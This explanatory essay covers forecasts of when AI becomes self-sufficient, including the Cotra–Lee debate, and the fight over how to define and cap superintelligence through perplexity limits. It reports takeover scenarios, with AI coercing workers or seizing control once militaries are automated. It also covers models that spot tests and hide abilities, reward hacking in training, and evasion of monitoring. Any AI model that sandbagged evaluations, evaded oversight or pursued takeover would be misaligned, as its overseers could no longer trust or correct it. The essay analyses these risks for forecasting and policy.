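People have some leverage over AI as long as it depends on them to mine its materials and repair its power lines. They would lose that leverage if AI became self-sufficient. In a January 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, along with the machines and industry that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

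To survive, the AIs would have to maintain the buildings, chips and power stations they run on. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power plants. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how intelligent AI is. An AI intelligent enough to run every mine and factory would still not be self-sufficient if people had never given it the robots to do the work. Cotra expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate quickly once they can, because doing so would make production faster and cheaper.

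An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that even an AI that thought it could rebuild its supply chain would be gambling unless it had tested all the necessary skills first. This gives a careful AI a reason to wait, but it would not restrain a reckless or mistaken one. Cotra thinks AI systems might still control the world earlier, while relying on people for important physical work.

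### The Cotra–Lee debate

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra works at METR, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not stated separately |
| Within 20 years | Not stated separately | Less than 10 per cent |
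| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | Not stated | 10 to 20 per cent |

Lee's pessimism comes from writing about robots. Six years earlier, he saw small robots delivering lunch to students at George Mason University and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars now work, but replacing most taxis will still take years.

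Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back mainly by their brains. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg with exactly the right force to avoid crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of cameras.

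Binder supports Cotra here. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to perform surgery, so machinery can do skilled work under human control. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

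Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after one week, when it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work.

Without people, robots would also have to repair each other. If each robot broke down after seven days' work and needed two days of another robot's time to fix, repairs would take up two sevenths of their working time. If a repair took seven days, they would have no time for anything else. Human bodies have the great advantage that they heal minor damage by themselves and can work for decades.

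Cotra thinks AI would need millions of robot bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. If companies made 10,000 useful humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass five million in the ninth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth, ignoring any that wore out. At that rate, the choice between these totals changes the date by less than a decade. Most of the gap between the two forecasts must come from elsewhere, such as Lee's view that the robots now on sale aren't good enough to count as the start of the trend.

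Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of workers know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. Where they haven't, she thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

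Cotra's first answer is most convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous. It is less convincing for the thousands of ordinary parts those factories also need, such as valves and seals, because automating the production of each one would earn much less. She thinks general-purpose robots would do most of this work, so her forecast relies heavily on robots learning unfamiliar tasks quickly.

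She also allows for a different route, in which a superintelligent system might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that although aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

### The last few tasks

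Lee expects automation to stop just short of replacing people altogether. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the factory floor and have a person carry parts to it than to build a robot that can also fetch the parts. Companies would therefore automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire someone for the rest.

The few tasks that still needed people would do little to slow economic growth. Using American data on what 402 industries buy from each other, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. But the economy may still stop completely without them. Even if only 1 per cent of the work requires people, AI still depends on them.

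But the people who did those last jobs might not have much power. Cotra describes a weaker milestone at which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. They would need working hands but no expertise, so the AI could replace anyone who refused. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

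Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would be needed alongside robots. Cotra thinks that millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, someone has to be there to do what the robots can't.

The number of people AI depends on matters for power because a small group is easier to control. Tens of millions of workers in many countries could halt AI by refusing to work, and no AI could easily threaten or bribe them all. If an AI needed only a few thousand workers, it might find enough volunteers or force people to help. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to count them properly and track how the number changes.

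Both say that evidence from the next few years could change their minds. Lee will watch how many humanoid robots companies build, and what the robots cost to buy and repair. Cotra wants to see measurements of how quickly robot hands are improving and how much of chip and power production runs without people. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

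### When people would be "worse than useless"

For AIs, barely surviving without people is very different from doing better without them. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra distinguishes three milestones by asking what would happen to output in some part of the economy if either the people or the AIs disappeared. The figures below are invented to illustrate these milestones, with the combined output of people and AIs set at 100.

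| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy: AI can just manage alone | 5 | 40 |
| Parity: losing AI hurts as much as losing people | 30 | 30 |
| Supremacy: people get in the way | 105 | 1 |

Farming is still at the first stage. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. Chess has reached the last stage, since adding a human partner to a chess program now mostly wastes time and money.

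Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. She thinks research is close to adequacy, and might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers, and the systems they produced could learn physical jobs from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

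Lee's examples count most against this last step. Waymo already had working driverless cars and still needed years to build more and get permission to use them. Better AI might shorten such delays, but it would still have to build factories and test its robots. Each of Cotra's dates also depends on the earlier ones, so a delay in research would push back everything that follows.

AI production supremacy would require far more than self-sufficiency. AI would have to do better without people than with them at mining, construction, engineering and much else. Cotra concludes that people would then be "worse than useless" at achieving any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as launching a rocket or generating electricity. Her claim excludes goals that depend on who achieves them, so people could still run their own marathons and hold their own elections.

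People could not enforce an election result by themselves. Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by that stage, and thinks AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. People would stay in power only as long as those systems obeyed them.

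## How does the choice of definition change forecasts and rules?

Cotra and Lee could compare their dates because they had agreed on what they were forecasting. Many published dates for AGI or superintelligence refer to different milestones, and rewording a question can move the forecast by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and, in a separate question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told researchers to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

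In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. A similar survey a year earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, had produced 2060 and 2164. The every-task date moved 13 years earlier between the surveys, but in 2023 alone, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 69 years later.

The answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. One possible reason is that the occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about which job machines would take over last, while people may have taken "every task" to mean short, self-contained pieces of work. If so, most of the 69-year gap comes from how people read the questions rather than from a real difference between the milestones.

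### A panel's 2050 and a forecasting group's 2027

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system existed, rather than when one would exist. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of that agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

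The 2050 date assumes that its condition holds. In that case, the experts' median answers give a 25 per cent chance before 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that the condition holds, gives an overall chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

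| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Companies prefer AI researchers alone to the best human ones alone | Probably 2027 |
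| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

The panel's date is some two decades later, but the difference in human standards can't explain the gap. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires AI to beat top experts, who are harder to beat than the panel's 90th-percentile professionals, so two groups that expected the same progress would give that milestone the later date.

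Other parts of the panel's question do push its date back. The system has to be on sale, it can't cost more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel has to accept that it qualifies. The panel also had to allow for laws or pauses that might slow AI down, whereas the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. These differences might account for several years, or more if governments impose a long pause. The rest of the gap is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

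Part of that disagreement may be due to timing. The panel answered before METR's November report on Anthropic, in which METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Even in its most aggressive earlier forecast, the AI Futures Project had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland was forecasting the same milestone both times, so the date moved only because his beliefs changed.

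Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company redacted the most important data from their report. But the panel had already underestimated progress on a public measure, METR's 80 per cent time horizon. The panel's three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

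Forecasters also use the word "superintelligence" differently, so a headline that predicts it in 2027 is ambiguous. Zvi uses it for systems that can fully automate AI research, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The AI Futures Project reserves the word for much more capable systems.

### When the exact threshold hardly matters

How much a stricter definition delays a forecast depends on how fast AI is improving. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a simple model for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would give up its human programmers to keep. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is then

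months = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in August 2026 that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the doubling time was 5 months and that the threshold was a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, reaching the threshold would take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Raising the threshold to 40-fold would add only 5 months, while a doubling time of 10 months would add 21 months.

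People who expect rapid exponential growth can disagree about the threshold and still give similar dates, but among people who expect slow progress, the same disagreement can put the dates decades apart. This applies only when a stricter definition requires more of the same ability. A definition that also required skilled robot hands could delay the date by much more, because faster programming might do little to improve them.

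### What a ban would have to specify

Forecasters can argue about a definition after the event, but a company needs to know beforehand whether it is about to break the law. The Future of Life Institute's petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence doesn't have to be that precise. A regulator who had to enforce its wording would need to settle at least the following:

| Wording | What the regulator would have to decide |
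|---|---|
| "All humans" | Whether the system has to beat each person or everyone working together, and whether people may use AI |
| "Essentially all" | How many failures the system may have, and whether some matter more than others |
| "Cognitive tasks" | Which tasks are on the list, and who updates it |
| "Significantly outperform" | How large the lead must be, and how much time and money the system may use |
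| "Development" | Whether the ban covers research, training, testing or only release |

If a ban defined superintelligence as requiring great breadth, a company could leave out one important ability, such as long-term memory, and argue that its system was not superintelligent. Customers could then add that ability themselves. A ban on systems that outperformed experts in a few dangerous fields would be harder to evade this way, but it would cover many more systems than the petition describes.

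Timing is an even bigger problem, because nobody can test whether a system outperforms all humans until it exists, and by then its developer has already broken the law. Someone might also have stolen a copy before the test, or the system might have detected the test and hidden some of its abilities. Drug regulators test finished products too, but an untested drug has no effect while it is in storage.

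A ban on development therefore needs a warning sign that regulators can measure earlier. Computing power is one option, since a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A ban that began at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would not have covered most of those models.

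### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

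OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)]

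where *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability of a correct token. In words, it is the exponential of the average negative log probability.

If a model gives the three tokens in "kettle is boiling" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. These average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, while a score of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

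In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days before the proposal, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave log-perplexities for several models on OpenAI's own computer code. Log-perplexity is the average before taking the exponential.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Reason usefully in steps |
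| A later model given open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Produce groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Perplexity is useful as a warning sign because it keeps falling after models have mastered the benchmarks of their day, and because regulators don't need to guess which new ability to test for. Developers can also estimate it in advance. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described predicting the model's final score from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore know before paying for a run that it would probably break a limit.

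OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit. It wants the conditions for passing that limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model, for example by reading its written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

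### People lost this contest years ago

A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a human score to measure from, and Pachocki doesn't give one. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in one experiment and estimated people's perplexity in another. People did worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which nobody would call superintelligent.

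Programmers might do better on code than those people did on ordinary text, but they probably wouldn't beat today's models. By this measure AI has been superhuman for years, including years when it was bad at most professional work. Perplexity can show that one model predicts better than another, but not how far either is above the best chemist or negotiator.

Regulators might get around this by learning which abilities appear at which level of perplexity, but so far they could do so only in hindsight. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. Pachocki expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

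Equal steps in perplexity may not be equal steps in ability either. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A fall in log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38 per cent of the distance to the floor if the floor is 0.60, but 17 per cent if it is 0.40.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but he thinks perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

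It misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, reflects only the first stage. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

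| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Zvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit at GPT-4's level would have done little to restrain OpenAI during those years, when its models learned to reason at length and became much better at mathematics and programming.

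This is a decisive objection to using perplexity alone, though OpenAI doesn't propose that. Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. He puts more weight on pretraining because OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. But OpenAI was presumably improving the rest of its training too, so the timing doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

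According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warns that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite.

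Auditors would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to spot. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gave a probability of one in a million to 1 per cent of the correct tokens, its score would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear.

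Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. If a training exercise is badly designed, a model can learn to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these training exercises and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan supports this with results from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which models with more pretraining did better. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But more capable models are also better at recognising tests, as he acknowledges, so some of the improvement may not be genuine. He also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Holding back pretraining could therefore make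 models easier to monitor, but if companies relied more on reinforcement learning instead, it could also make misaligned behaviour more likely.

### Could companies make it work?

Companies would have to measure perplexity in the same way, which is hard because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with negative log probabilities that add up to 80. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference of 0.20 is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale.

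Dividing by the text's length in bytes solves this problem, because that length is the same for every model. Microsoft avoided it by using the same tokens and test text as OpenAI, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Other companies would also need a shared test, and it would have to stay secret because a model trained on it would predict it far too well.

A limit could also create risks later. Larsen and colleagues expect researchers to keep finding better training methods that they aren't allowed to use, so AI could improve very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone stole the methods. They also think further training might already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on pretraining research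 as well, because a delay would give people more time to prepare and the first standard could be improved.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of developing new models, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. Regulators could limit a model's ability to evade monitoring without deciding whether the model outperforms all humans, and a model might become dangerous long before it does.

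But testing only finished models brings back the problem of timing. Kaplan's partial answer is to have outside auditors work inside the companies, and to make developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor. Waiting would stop an untested model from speeding up development of the next one, but the untested model would already exist, and someone could still steal it.
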